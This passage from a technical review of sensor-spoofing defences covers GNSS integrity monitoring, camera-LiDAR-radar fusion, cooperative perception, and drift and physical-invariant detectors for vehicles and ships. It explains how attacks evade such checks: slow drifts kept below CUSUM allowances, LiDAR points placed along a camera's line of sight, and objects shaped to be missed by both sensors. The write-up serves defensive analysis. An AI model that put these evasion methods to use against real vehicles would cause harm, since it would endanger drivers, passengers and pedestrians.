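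The test also takes its noise level, $\sigma$, from the network it is checking, whereas a GNSS engineer can estimate $\sigma$ from physics and years of monitoring. In the beacon example, doubling $\sigma$ to 10 metres would reduce the statistic from 72 to 18, too low to trigger the alarm. Valentin and colleagues found their network slightly overconfident and suggest increasing its standard deviations by about 20% for safety-critical use. They added the check because the network can be confidently wrong on unfamiliar images, but an input that made the network wrong and also raised its $\sigma$ could weaken the check.

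### Whether the corners fail independently

All four estimates come from the same image, lens and network. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their test gets worse as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect perfectly correlated errors. If every corner moves a few pixels to the right, the corners still fit an aircraft pointing slightly further left, and if they spread apart in the right proportions, they fit an aircraft closer to the runway. Both errors have the form $H\mathbf{c}$.

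Such errors can occur without an attacker. If a camera slips in its mounting, all the corners shift together. If the network picks out a parallel runway of the same length and width, the corners fit perfectly, but the position is wrong by the distance between the two runways. Convincing runway markings or lights in the wrong place would have the same effect, and no check on the camera would reveal them because the scene itself is misleading.

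The follow-up study by Bruvik and colleagues makes the assumption of independence explicit. It calculates protection levels for the same kind of system, where a protection level is a bound that the true error exceeds only with a stated small probability. An aircraft compares this bound with the largest error it can tolerate and stops relying on the system if the bound is greater. For each coordinate $j$ the protection level is

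$$PL_j = \Bigl(\max_S g_{S,j}\Bigr)\,\bar\lambda + k\,\sigma_j$$

The last term is a margin for ordinary noise. In the first term, $S$ is a set of corners that might be faulty, and $g_{S,j}$ is the worst ratio of position error to residual that a fault in those corners can produce. The factor $\bar\lambda$ is the largest residual, in units of the noise, that a fault could cause and still have more than the permitted probability of passing the test. In the beacon example, a fault in the first reading has a ratio of about 1.8 metres per unit of residual. A fault in the second reading causes a position error with no residual, so its ratio is infinite, which makes the protection level infinite too.

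If any combination of measurements may be false, the protection level is always infinite, because some combination of errors has the form $H\mathbf{c}$. The designer therefore has to assume that some faults won't occur. With four corners, the calculation can allow for only one faulty corner at a time, because the other three provide just enough measurements to determine the six unknowns.

This restriction is severe because a runway end in the wrong place, the mistake Valentin and colleagues used as their example, moves two corners at once. The shift in their example left large residuals, but other shifts of the same two corners leave none, so no finite bound can cover every such shift.

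Bruvik and colleagues justify ignoring such cases by assuming that each corner fails independently, with a probability of one in 10,000. Two of the four corners would then fail together in about six images per 100 million, far below the permitted risk of one in 100,000. But if one faulty image in ten had two bad corners, double faults would occur in about 4 images in 100,000, four times the permitted risk. The researchers say that no failure records like those for satellites exist for neural networks, and they leave measuring real failure rates to future work.

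The bounds are wide even when failures are independent. In a simulation with an error of one pixel per coordinate, the protection level along the runway was over 400 metres at a distance of one kilometre. Using 30 points along the runway edges instead of four corners reduced it to below 26 metres. But extra points from the same image reduce only the errors they do not share, so the benefit on a real approach could be much smaller.

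A second instrument also narrowed the position bounds considerably. At two kilometres, the sideways and vertical bounds were between 24 and 52 metres when the software worked out the aircraft's orientation from the image. When another instrument supplied the orientation, they fell to about 2.5 metres sideways and 6 metres vertically. This calculation treats the supplied orientation as exact, which is optimistic.

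Comparing a camera's measurements with those of other instruments may be a more valuable check than comparing the four runway corners in its image with each other. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes a landing system that computes the aircraft's position from the runway corners and feeds it, as an independent measurement, into the software that combines the aircraft's sensor readings. A GNSS spoofer on the ground does not change where the corners appear in the image. However, the measurement would no longer be independent if the aircraft used its GNSS position to decide where in the image to look for the runway, as Baidu's Apollo software did with traffic lights.

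### Position sources outside the satellites

A phone can also estimate its position without GNSS. It can compare the strength of signals from nearby Wi-Fi access points, mobile-network masts and Bluetooth devices, whose locations are listed in databases. It can also measure how long internet messages take to reach servers at known places. These methods are much less precise than GNSS, but a spoofer has to fake their inputs separately.

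Having several sources doesn't help if the software favours the one that looks most precise. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services*, found that Android's combined location followed spoofed GNSS signals even when the position from Wi-Fi and mobile networks contradicted them. GNSS normally deserves more trust because its errors are smaller, but the software kept favouring it when the signals were false.

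One proposed defence extends RAIM (receiver autonomous integrity monitoring). The phone forms many small groups of measurements, such as GPS alone, GPS with Galileo, or three Wi-Fi access points, and computes a position from each. It smooths these positions with data from its motion sensors and then tests how well its reported position fits all of them. Each type of source has the same total weight, however many groups it contributes, so a large number of fake Wi-Fi access points can outweigh the genuine ones but not the satellites and the mobile network.

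*Extending RAIM with a Gaussian Mixture of Opportunistic Information* (2024) describes an earlier version of the method that already allowed for false Wi-Fi and mobile-network stations. It assumed that the phone's own motion sensors could be trusted because nobody could alter them without hacking the phone. That is too optimistic because sound can make a gyroscope report false rotation, although combining such an attack with the others would be difficult.

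The researchers tested the newer version with ordinary Android phones on 68 drives at Jammertest in 2024. At a false alarm rate of 10%, it detected between 86% and 90% of the readings in which GNSS was more than 30 metres off, depending on how many of the possible groups it tried. It took about four seconds on average to detect an attack. In a second experiment, they combined spoofed GNSS signals with recorded Wi-Fi, mobile-network and Bluetooth signals from the same false route. The method's detection rate for these false readings was up to 58 percentage points higher than that of the simpler detectors they compared it with.

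The false alarm rate is the main weakness. The phones recorded a GNSS position every second, so a rate of 10% means about six false alarms a minute, whereas designers of RAIM for aircraft aim for one in 100,000 or fewer. A taxi company looking for drivers who fake their routes could perhaps tolerate this by waiting for many alarms in a row, but that wouldn't work for a vehicle that had to react to each alarm.

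The method also assumes that some genuine signals always get through. Liu and Papadimitratos argue that an attacker can hardly jam every genuine access point and mast, and in their second experiment the genuine network signals were present throughout. In a remote place, there may be few such signals. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025), by the same researchers, gives an idea of how much this matters. It compares the GNSS position with positions already computed from Wi-Fi and mobile networks, which it assumes have not been manipulated. With false alarm rates between 5% and 15%, a version that used only these positions caught 81% to 96% of false readings in simulated city driving, but only 36% to 54% on phones at Jammertest. Jammertest takes place around a village, where network positions were inaccurate and arrived only every three to ten seconds.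 Adding the phones' motion sensors raised the detection rate there by up to 32 percentage points.

A receiver can also check GPS against other satellite systems, which are available wherever GPS is. At Jammertest the spoofers left GLONASS and BeiDou alone, so a receiver could in principle have noticed that GPS disagreed with them. But Liu and Papadimitratos observed that an attack on one system could also make a phone lose the others, because the strong signal disturbed its antenna's gain. The phone then lacked the true measurements that would have exposed the false ones.

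Wi-Fi positions are less independent of GNSS than they appear. Phones supply the data for access-point databases by reporting which access points they detect and their own position, which they get from GNSS. During the tests in Norway, spoofed phones fed false locations into these databases. Positions computed from network signals were normally within 200 metres of the true location, but the attacks caused errors mostly between 600 and 700 metres. Timing at the mobile network's masts also failed, though the false satellite signals may not have been the only cause, because some jammers at the event also targeted mobile-phone frequencies.

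## Agreement between cameras, LiDAR and radar

Self-driving cars carry several kinds of sensor, partly so that the sensors can make up for each other's weaknesses. Cameras record colour and texture, LiDAR measures shape and distance, and radar measures distance and speed. Radar gives less detail but works well in fog and rain. A false reading from one sensor should therefore conflict with readings from the others, but this helps only if the car's software checks for conflicts.

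### Why fusing is not checking

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings. Khan and colleagues describe two main designs. In early fusion, the software projects each LiDAR point onto the camera image, attaches the visual features there, and passes the result to one neural network that detects objects. In late fusion, separate detectors process the image and the LiDAR points, and a later step matches their results. That step projects the LiDAR detector's box onto the image and accepts a match if its overlap with the camera detector's box exceeds a set share of the area the two boxes cover together.

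Neither design has to report a conflict. Suppose the camera software estimates that a car is 30 metres away, with a standard deviation of 3 metres, while the LiDAR measures 20 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard way to combine the two weights each by the inverse of its variance:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{30/3^2 + 20/0.3^2}{1/3^2 + 1/0.3^2} \approx 20.1$$

The result looks precise and hides the conflict. A check would divide the 10-metre difference by its standard deviation, $\sqrt{3^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 3$ metres. The ratio is 3.3, which normal errors would exceed only about once in a thousand readings. Android's combined location similarly hid a conflict when it followed spoofed satellite signals and ignored Wi-Fi.

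The software needs a rule for deciding whether an object is present when the camera and LiDAR disagree. If it reports an object whenever either sensor detects one, an attacker can create a false object by fooling one sensor but must fool both to hide a real one. If it requires both to detect the object, an attacker can hide a real object by fooling one sensor but must fool both to create a false one. If radar is added and the software follows the majority, an attacker must fool two sensors to do either.

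Engineers have good reason to merge conflicting results without raising an alarm, since detectors also disagree when there is no attack. If a camera detector and a LiDAR detector each independently missed 5% of pedestrians, they would disagree on 9.5% of them. Cho and colleagues point out that checks based on detectors' outputs inherit the detectors' mistakes, especially for small objects such as pedestrians and cyclists.

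Sensor-fusion networks learn from data in which the sensors nearly always agree, so ordinary training does little to prepare them for conflicts. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) attacked fusion networks through the camera alone, although LiDAR supplies most of the information about distance and shape. A patch attached to a vehicle made a network miss it. Zhang and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data by one second in another fusion network, which then missed a vehicle ten metres ahead even though the camera images were current.

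Systems that combine cameras and radar are also vulnerable. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five fusion designs with eight ways of altering the camera image and three ways of altering the radar data. Even moderate changes to the image caused severe errors in detecting objects and estimating distance, while the radar changes had less effect. The study recommends that future systems estimate each sensor's current reliability, check whether the sensors agree, and rely on the others when one fails.

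Camera-LiDAR fusion stops most attacks that ignore the camera. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton and colleagues added fake cars to recorded LiDAR data, ignoring what the camera showed. The attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of the four fusion networks. It succeeded more often against the fourth, but nearly 40% of the objects that network detected were false even without an attack.

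### When a comparison can expose a false reading

Comparing two sensors is a useful check under three conditions:

1. Both sensors observe the fact in question.
2. They fail for different reasons.
3. One attacker cannot easily reach both.

Adding a second sensor of the same type rarely meets the last two. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that duplicate sensors help against random attacks but not against an attacker who has studied that type of sensor.

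The table applies the conditions to a car with one camera and one LiDAR.

| Attack | Both observe the fact? | Different reasons for failure? | Hard to reach both? | Does comparing help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian painted on the road | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fake laser echoes above an empty road | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fake laser echoes in line with a real car | No, one camera does not measure distance | Yes | Yes, but the attacker has no need to | Rarely |
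| Real object shaped to be missed by both | Yes | No, its shape misleads both detectors | No, one object is enough | No |

Comparing camera and LiDAR data easily exposes a pedestrian painted on the road. Paint changes the colour of a surface but hardly changes its shape, so the LiDAR measures flat road where the camera software reports a person. The comparison does not expose stickers on a stop sign, which leave the sign's shape unchanged.

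A fake LiDAR echo is easy to expose with a camera only if the attacker puts it where the image shows no object. A camera records an object's direction but not its distance. A point $X$ metres to the side and $Z$ metres ahead appears in the image at a position proportional to $X/Z$, so a point twice as far ahead and twice as far to the side appears in the same place. An attacker who moves an object's LiDAR echo along the camera's line of sight therefore creates almost no disagreement between the two sensors.

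Hallyburton and colleagues describe a frustum attack, named after the pyramid-shaped region behind and in front of an object in the camera's view. The attacker places fake LiDAR points in that region so they line up with a real car. The camera software detects a car in that direction, and the fusion software may take the car's distance from the fake points. In one example, a real car 25 metres away returned 238 points. Twenty fake points in a random cluster about seven metres behind it were enough to make the network report the car there instead.

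Apparent size gives some indication of distance, but often too little to reveal a mismatch. At 32 metres, a car looks 78% as wide and as tall as at 25 metres. If the bounding boxes for the two distances share a centre, they overlap by $0.78^2$, or about 61%, so a late-fusion rule that requires 50% overlap would accept the match.

The researchers simulated more than 75 million such attacks on seven detection networks, four of which fused camera and LiDAR. For nearly every real car between 15 and 40 metres away, some combination of distance and number of points produced a false object. This is a generous measure of success, because a real attacker would have to find a working combination without trying them all. But the attack requires no knowledge of the network, and fewer than 20 points on average were enough for nearly all the networks.

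They also tested the laser equipment on a real LiDAR and could move the fake points towards and away from a real car. The attacker's equipment and the victim's sensor were both stationary. To study the effect on driving, they altered recorded data, ran the Apollo software on it and replayed its commands in a simulator. The simulated car braked hard for an object that was not there.

One defence, LIFE, compares LiDAR with a pair of cameras. Hallyburton and colleagues argue that it would miss the frustum attack because it compares the two kinds of data largely in the flat image, where they agree. They inferred this from LIFE's design without running it. Using two cameras still seems sound in principle. With cameras half a metre apart, the angle between their lines of sight to a car is about 1.15 degrees at 25 metres and 0.9 degrees at 32 metres, a small but measurable difference. Radar also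 measures distance directly, so it could contradict the fake echoes if it can separate the objects.

**An object shaped to be missed** by both camera and LiDAR defeats the comparison most thoroughly. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) used a computer to alter the shapes of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, until neither detector recognised them. The altered cone looks only a little worn. Changing an object's shape changes both the LiDAR points and the camera's pixels, so one object attacks both sensors without any timing or aiming.

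The attack succeeded more than 91% of the time across three types of object, each tested in 100 recorded driving scenes. The researchers then printed an altered cone at less than a sixth of full size and placed it at 20 positions on a model road. The software detected the altered cone at two of the positions and an ordinary cone at 19. In a driving simulator, a car travelling at 30 km/h under Apollo's control hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary cone every time.

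These results assume an attacker with full knowledge of the detectors, although objects designed for one system also fooled others about 75% of the time. The experiments used fusion by fixed rules, not by a neural network, and no full-sized self-driving car drove towards a printed cone. The best defence the researchers tried, a filter that smooths the sensor data, still let 66% of attacks succeed, and they did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

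The LiDAR still received laser pulses reflected from the cone, but the detector did not recognise the pattern as an object. A simpler test that checks only whether anything sticks up from the road might therefore find objects that both detectors miss. Radar may also help, but Cao and colleagues warn that an object's shape affects radar data too, and that neural networks also interpret those data. Khan and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a physical attack interfered with camera, LiDAR and radar together.

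### How hard it is to fake agreement

An attacker could also send each sensor a separate false signal and make the signals match. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated this on 400 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives. They inserted a false car in half of the scenes and a false pedestrian in the other half, 20 to 40 metres ahead. To do this, they pasted a picture of the object into the camera image and added a matching cluster of LiDAR points at the same place. They counted the attack as successful if the network reported the right kind of object there with a confidence above 0.5.

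The attack succeeded in 342 of 400 attempts (85.5%), including 176 of 200 for cars and 166 of 200 for pedestrians. Khan and Hasan tested only how the software handled the attack data. They assumed that an infrared projector and a LiDAR spoofer could produce the data, and did not build a physical attack.

Even as a simulation, the study does not show that agreement between the sensors caused the result. The detection network was PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues list as a LiDAR-only design. Khan and Hasan describe attaching camera features to the LiDAR points first, but they report no trial with the false points alone or the false picture alone, so the points alone might have fooled the network just as often. A detector can also be expected to accept a faithful copy of a real car, because comparing the sensors cannot reveal a forgery when the data from both sensors exactly match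 what a real object would produce.

The open question is whether anyone could produce such data on a road. Khan and colleagues list several obstacles in their review:

- Car cameras have filters that block most infrared light, so a pattern invisible to people needs far more power to register.
- Too much power saturates the camera's pixels and spoils the pattern, while sunlight, dust and humidity weaken it.
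- The attacker has to know roughly how the camera and LiDAR are mounted relative to each other.
- The two false signals have to arrive within about 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other.

Timing may be the easiest of these. A car travelling at 54 km/h moves 75 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, which barely changes the direction of an object 30 metres straight ahead. Aiming is harder, since a pedestrian half a metre wide at that distance spans only about one degree, and the picture and the LiDAR points must coincide within that degree while the car moves. Hallyburton and colleagues had not shown even one laser tracking a moving car. Later work has attacked the LiDAR of moving cars, so aiming is becoming less of an obstacle.

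Two attacks also have to succeed at the same time. If each worked in 90% of frames, independently of the other, both would work in 81%. Both would work for six frames in a row 28% of the time, compared with 53% for one attack alone.

Comparing sensors is therefore a real defence against an attacker who uses two transmitters, because the attacker has to coordinate them. It helps much less against attacks that need no coordination. The altered cone sits in the road, and the frustum attack uses the camera's view of a real car. A flat mirror may be another example, since it reflects both visible light and laser pulses. Its reflection appears in the same place to every viewer, so a camera and a LiDAR could both detect the same phantom without the attacker having to coordinate anything.

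### Few tests against informed attackers

Defences that compare sensors have had little testing against adaptive attackers. In 16 of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, researchers proposed fusion as a defence, often without evidence that it would stop the attack they had demonstrated, let alone a coordinated one.

No defence from 2025 or 2026 appears to have combined a comparison between a car's sensors with a published test against an adaptive attacker. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists a 2026 defence by El-Fatyany that screens the inputs to a fusion network and was tested on recorded drives. It also lists MMCert, a 2024 method with a mathematical guarantee for networks that use several kinds of input, but MMCert was tested on videos of human activities and pictures of food. Detectors of adversarial images often failed once attackers adapted to them, so high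 detection rates against older attacks should be treated as weak evidence.

### Whether an object belongs in the scene

The surroundings also provide evidence. A stop sign in the middle of a motorway is suspicious, and so is a junction where the map shows a stop sign but the camera software finds none. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks that make a camera misread a traffic sign lead to a traffic violation only if the car has no map data to contradict the misreading. They consider context checks most effective outdoors, where a scene contains many features that have to fit together.

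However, an unusual object may still be real. Suppose that a pedestrian is present in one of 100,000 motorway scenes, and that the sensor data are 1,000 times more likely if a pedestrian is there than if not. The chance that the pedestrian is real is then about 1%. The detection is probably false, but the risk of hitting someone is still too high to ignore. Context can justify slowing down and gathering more evidence, but it rarely justifies deleting an object.

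An attacker can also choose an object that fits the scene. Cao and colleagues picked a traffic cone partly because people expect cones on roads. A false pedestrian beside a crossing would look equally ordinary, and fake points behind a real car are where another car could easily be.

Maps can also fail as a check on the camera. A car uses its position to find the relevant part of the map, so a GNSS spoofer can make a genuine sign look out of place. Some cars also build or update their maps while driving, and a map built from manipulated camera input cannot be used to check that input. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which one roadside torch or printed patch corrupted such a map.

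### What other vehicles report

Vehicles can also share what their sensors detect, which is called cooperative perception. Its main strength is that the vehicles see the scene from different positions. The frustum attack works along one line of sight, so a car at the side of the road would have a clear view of the empty space where the victim's software reports an object. Zhang and colleagues describe schemes that compare camera or LiDAR data between vehicles, and others that use reports from many vehicles to check GPS positions.

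*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* notes that a car out of communication range gets no help from other vehicles. Vehicles in range can help only if they see the same spot, and on an empty road at night there may be no other vehicles.

Comparing views from several vehicles helps less when the vehicles share a weakness. Cao and colleagues' altered objects fooled the detectors more than 95% of the time on average across different approach positions and angles. A second car with the same software would therefore probably miss the cone too, and its report would make the wrong conclusion look more certain. A painted pedestrian or a mirror can also fool several cars at once, even if they all accurately report what they detect.

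A participant may also deliberately send false data. An attacker who could previously change only the victim's surroundings can now send data straight to its software. As with redundant measurements, a conflict between two reports does not show which one is false, and a majority vote works only if fewer than half of the vehicles send false reports, deliberately or not.

Few vehicles see any one spot, so a small number sending false reports can form a majority. An attacker who can join under several identities may need only one transmitter to form such a majority. Tying each identity to a registered vehicle makes this harder, but it does not stop the owner from lying or protect the vehicle's sensors. Zhang and colleagues say the value of cooperation depends on communication quality and on assumptions about whom to trust.

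If a car brakes whenever another vehicle reports a pedestrian, one vehicle sending false reports can stop traffic, but if it waits for a second report, it may ignore the only vehicle that can see a child behind a parked van. A more cautious rule lets an outside report slow the car or direct its sensors to a place, but never cancel an obstacle that the car's own sensors detect. False reports can then still cause delays, but they cannot make the car drive into a pedestrian it has detected.

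To compare reports, vehicles also have to place their observations on a common map, which usually requires GNSS. If spoofing shifts one car's position by three metres, a pedestrian it has correctly detected may appear in the next lane, making it look as if the car is falsifying its reports.

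## Agreement over time and with known motion

A receiver can also use drift monitoring, which checks whether its computed position or time has changed faster than the real one could. A ship cannot cover ten kilometres in a minute, and a clock that was right a second ago cannot now be wrong by a millisecond. Drift monitoring can still detect a spoofer whose pseudoranges all agree if the spoofer moves the false position too quickly.

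### What limits an honest change

The simplest check is whether the vehicle is capable of the reported motion. In *GNSS Lies, GNSS Truth*, Psiaki, O'Hanlon and colleagues describe a later test on the yacht from the Mediterranean experiment. Their false signals moved its displayed position from the Adriatic to the coast of Libya in 50 minutes, at a speed that exceeded 900 knots. They had programmed a straight line between the two places, so the Earth's curvature put the false track beneath Italy and Sicily, at one point more than 23 kilometres underground.

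Any limit on speed or height would have exposed this attack, yet the GPS unit on the bridge still displayed a speed of 621 knots at one point. An unattended autopilot would have needed a detector to catch the false readings, although the team, which wanted a dramatic example, noted that the crew could see they were false without one.

The receiver's clock allows a much finer check. It runs slightly fast or slow, but at a nearly steady rate that the receiver can measure and subtract. *A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (Baweja, 2026) examined a receiver whose clock drifted by 27 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) every second. Once this drift was subtracted, the unpredictable part was at most about 3 nanoseconds over one second. Light travels less than a metre in 3 nanoseconds.

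An inertial measurement unit (IMU) combines accelerometers and gyroscopes. Software adds up the measured acceleration to get the speed, then adds up the speed to get the distance, so small errors grow quickly. A constant error $a$ in the acceleration causes a position error of $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ after time $t$. If $a$ is 0.01 m/s², the position is off by half a metre after ten seconds, 18 metres after a minute and 65 kilometres after an hour. An IMU is therefore a good check on GNSS over seconds, but needs correction from GNSS or another source over longer periods.

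### How a slow attack gets through

That correction gives a patient attacker a way in. Suppose a navigation filter predicts the position from the IMU every $T$ seconds, compares it with the GNSS position, and corrects the prediction by a fraction $g$ of the difference. The attacker makes the false position drift at speed $v$. The difference $r$ grows until each correction is as large as each new step of the drift:

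$$g\,r = vT, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{vT}{g}$$

With a drift of 5 centimetres per second, one correction per second and $g = 0.1$, the difference levels off at half a metre, while the position error grows by three metres every minute for as long as the attack lasts. An alarm set at a difference of one metre would never go off.

The defender could stop correcting the prediction for a while, so that the whole drift shows up in the difference. But the prediction's own error also grows during that time and can hide a slow attack just as well. The defender has to choose how long to wait between tests.

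Bhatti and Humphreys calculated the best interval between tests for their ship detector, which compares GPS readings with the ship's heading and speed. If the interval is too short, the drift an attacker causes between tests looks like the effect of an ocean current, and if it is too long, the attacker can finish before the next test.

In one example, the ship must stay within three kilometres of its route, the false drift is between 0.1 and 1 metre per second, and the crew accepts one false alarm a month. The best interval between tests is about 100 minutes, but the worst attack still has a 67% chance of pushing the ship past the limit undetected. At one metre per second, the ship drifts three kilometres in 50 minutes, so half of such attacks would start after one test and reach the limit before the next. The risk almost disappears if the limit is seven kilometres and exceeds 90% if it is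 400 metres or less.

For the yacht's 200-metre limit, the best interval was about 250 seconds, and the calculated risk was 90%. The yacht drifted past the limit in less than seven minutes, which allowed time for only one or two tests. The yacht's speed log was broken, so the researchers assumed a constant speed of 15 knots. They doubt that any detector using a ship's usual navigation sensors could reliably catch such a subtle attack in time.

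Such an error can grow large without an independent fix. In June 1995, the GPS antenna cable of the cruise ship Royal Majesty came loose soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston. The GPS unit switched to estimating the position from compass and speed, and the crew didn't notice. Near Nantucket, the ship was 31 kilometres off its track. The buoys there were independent evidence of its position, but the crew trusted the display. They misidentified one buoy, ignored the absence of another, and ran aground.

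### A clock that was a millisecond wrong

Drift in time can be even harder to detect than drift in position. If a spoofer delays every satellite's signal equally, the receiver's position stays the same and only its clock offset changes. The measurements still agree with one another, so RAIM detects no fault. Power grids and mobile networks may tolerate a time error of only about a microsecond.

Baweja reconstructed the clock readings of a survey-grade receiver from a recording of real spoofing at Jammertest in 2024. The attack shifted the receiver's time by about 1.01 milliseconds, a thousand times the error such users can tolerate. Throughout, the receiver reported that its time was accurate to within 51 nanoseconds.

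One way to catch a slow change is to add up small discrepancies until they become significant. Engineers call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. After each reading, the software updates a running total:

$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + z_n - k)$$

Here $z_n$ is the latest discrepancy, in units of the normal noise, and $k$ is an allowance that keeps ordinary noise from accumulating. The alarm goes off when $S_n$ exceeds a threshold. If the attack adds no more than $k$ to each reading, $S_n$ never builds up, however long the attack lasts.

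In Baweja's example, the noise is 22 nanoseconds, $k$ is 0.5 and the receiver takes one reading per second, so a drift below about 11 nanoseconds per second never triggers the alarm. At that rate, the error passes a microsecond after a minute and a half and reaches 955 microseconds after a day. Baweja concludes that a test cannot put any finite bound on the undetected error if it relies only on a clock the receiver keeps correcting with GNSS.

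The recorded attack illustrates this limit less well than Baweja suggests. The clock test raised its alarm only when the error had reached 993 microseconds, which Baweja attributes to the slowness of the attack. But nearly all of the error built up within about four minutes, at an average of 4 microseconds per second, which is hundreds of times faster than the drift the test is expected to miss. A sudden jump near the end would better explain the late alarm.

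A second, more successful test compared the clock offsets implied by the individual satellites, which normally agree to within about 22 nanoseconds, and raised an alarm when the spread exceeded 110. The alarm came about four minutes before the attack had fully taken over the receiver, but by then the time was already wrong by 0.3 to 3.7 microseconds, depending on how one extrapolates the clock's earlier behaviour. The test worked because the false signals were slightly inconsistent with one another. Baweja acknowledges that a more careful spoofer might avoid this discrepancy and that nobody has measured how often the test would then fail.

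After an alarm, the receiver can ignore the satellites and keep time with its own oscillator. Baweja bounds the further error over a recovery time $\tau$ by

$$5\,\sigma_{\text{test}} + K\,\sigma_{\text{clock}}(\tau)$$

The first term, about 111 nanoseconds, is the largest offset that could pass the test. The second term contains $\sigma_{\text{clock}}$, the oscillator's uncertainty, which grows with time. The bound is 114 nanoseconds after one second and 458 after a minute.

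These figures exclude any error introduced before the alarm. They also use $K = 1$, a bound of one standard deviation, which a normally distributed error exceeds about a third of the time. With $K = 5$, the bound after a minute is 1,844 nanoseconds, too much for a user who needs accuracy within a microsecond. A better oscillator would lower the bound considerably. With $K = 1$, Baweja's model gives 266 nanoseconds after five minutes for a quartz oscillator kept at a constant temperature and 126 for a rubidium clock, though the study did not measure either.

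### Better sensors and fewer reflections

Sensor quality also matters for position. GPS World's *GNSS Spoofing Detection* reports a worst-case test by the University of Texas on a car fitted with several grades of IMU. The attack begins while the car waits at a traffic light. When the car pulls away, the false signals show the same movement shifted by a fraction of a second, so the error grows gradually from zero as the car speeds up. After ten seconds, a shift of 0.05 seconds caused an error of only half a metre, and a shift of 0.15 seconds caused an error of two metres.

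The detector measures how badly the GNSS data fit the motion recorded by the IMU. Reflections from buildings also make the fit worse, so the alarm threshold has to be higher among tall buildings. The team tried three time shifts, with these results:

| IMU | Threshold for streets with few reflections | Threshold for streets among tall buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial grade | Detected all three within one second | Missed the smallest shift |
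| Consumer grade | Detected all three within two seconds | Detected only the largest shift |

The cheaper IMU produced a weaker alarm signal because the software gave its measurements less weight and followed the false GNSS data more closely. The errors in this test are small compared with the three-metre error that made the simulated car drive through a red light. They roughly equal the car's speed multiplied by the time shift, so they stop growing once the car reaches a steady speed. A false position that keeps drifting would be more dangerous, but it would also give the detector more time to catch it.

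### Slow drift in self-driving cars

*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) showed that false GPS signals could mislead a production-grade self-driving system that combines GPS with other sensors. It was the first test of whether such systems resist GPS spoofing in practice, as many people had expected. The result does not show how well current cars resist these attacks, but it does show that a fusion system needs an explicit check for disagreement between sensors that grows slowly.

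*High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) presents such a check. At each time step, it subtracts the movement measured by the car's other sensors from the movement implied by GNSS, and divides the difference by its normal uncertainty. It keeps a running total, similar to a CUSUM, of differences above the usual level. A neural network then evaluates the current difference, how it is changing and how long it has lasted. The system raises an alarm only after several suspicious time steps in a row.

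The team trained the detector on part of one collection of normal and spoofed drives. They tested it on the rest of that collection and, without further adjustment, on two others:

| Test data | Normal time steps flagged as spoofed | Attacks detected | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collection, drives not used in training | 0.3% | All | 3.5 seconds |
| Second collection | 1.3% | 3 of 4 | 19 seconds |
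| Third collection | 12.7% | 2 of 2 | 35 seconds |

Performance was much worse on unfamiliar drives. At half a metre per second, the speed used on the yacht, a false position moves more than 17 metres in 35 seconds. On the third collection, a simpler detector also found both attacks, taking 25.5 seconds on average and raising no false alarms. It was based on an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predictions with measurements. The comparison covers only two attacks, so it is far from conclusive, but it gives little reason to prefer the more complicated detector.

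When the team removed the running total, the detector missed half of the attacks in the first collection and took 166 seconds to raise an alarm for the others. The accumulated evidence therefore matters more than any single difference. The researchers assumed that the attacker could not affect the motion sensors, but attackers can counter inertial checks by making inertial sensors produce false motion readings. The researchers also did not test an attacker who adapted the drift to the detector.

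### Physical invariants

A vehicle's response to its own controls is also predictable. Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property that a physical system always has because its state follows physical laws. A car's turning rate, for example, is

$$\dot\psi = \frac{v}{l}\,\sin\beta$$

where $v$ is its speed, $l$ the distance from its centre of mass to the rear axle, and $\beta$ the angle between its body and its direction of travel, which depends on the steering. If the wheels point straight ahead while the gyroscope reports a sharp turn, something is wrong.

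*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) used equations of this kind to protect a small drone and a model car. It first learns the vehicle's physical properties from recorded data. During operation, it predicts each sensor reading, compares the prediction with the actual reading, and adds up the differences with a CUSUM. These checks used about 5% of the drone's computing power and 2% of the car's.

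They compared SAVIOR with an earlier detector that Choi, Lee and colleagues described in *Detecting attacks against robotic vehicles*. The earlier detector used simpler linear equations and added up errors over a fixed time window. SAVIOR detected more attacks, did so faster, and raised fewer false alarms.

Quinonez and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who altered the gyroscope and GPS readings as much as possible without triggering the alarm. The drone still went off course, but less than with the older detector. This result is more informative than a detection rate because it shows how much damage an undetected attacker can do.

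The remaining damage depends largely on how accurately the software predicts the vehicle's motion. Wind, worn tyres or a heavier load make the predictions worse, so the designer has to allow larger differences between prediction and measurement to avoid constant false alarms. Abdo, Malek and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit these inaccuracies.

### Whether an object existed a moment ago

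A real car eight metres ahead of a vehicle was usually visible in the previous LiDAR scan, while a forged car may appear without having been in any earlier one.

You, Hau and Demetriou (2021), in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, used this difference in a detector called 3D-TC2. It works as follows:

1. A neural network uses the previous 20 scans to predict a map of the current scene as seen from above, divided into cells labelled "vehicle", "pedestrian", "bike", "background" or "other".
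2. A separate object detector examines the current scan and draws a box around each object it finds.
3. The software places each box on the predicted map and finds the most common label inside it.
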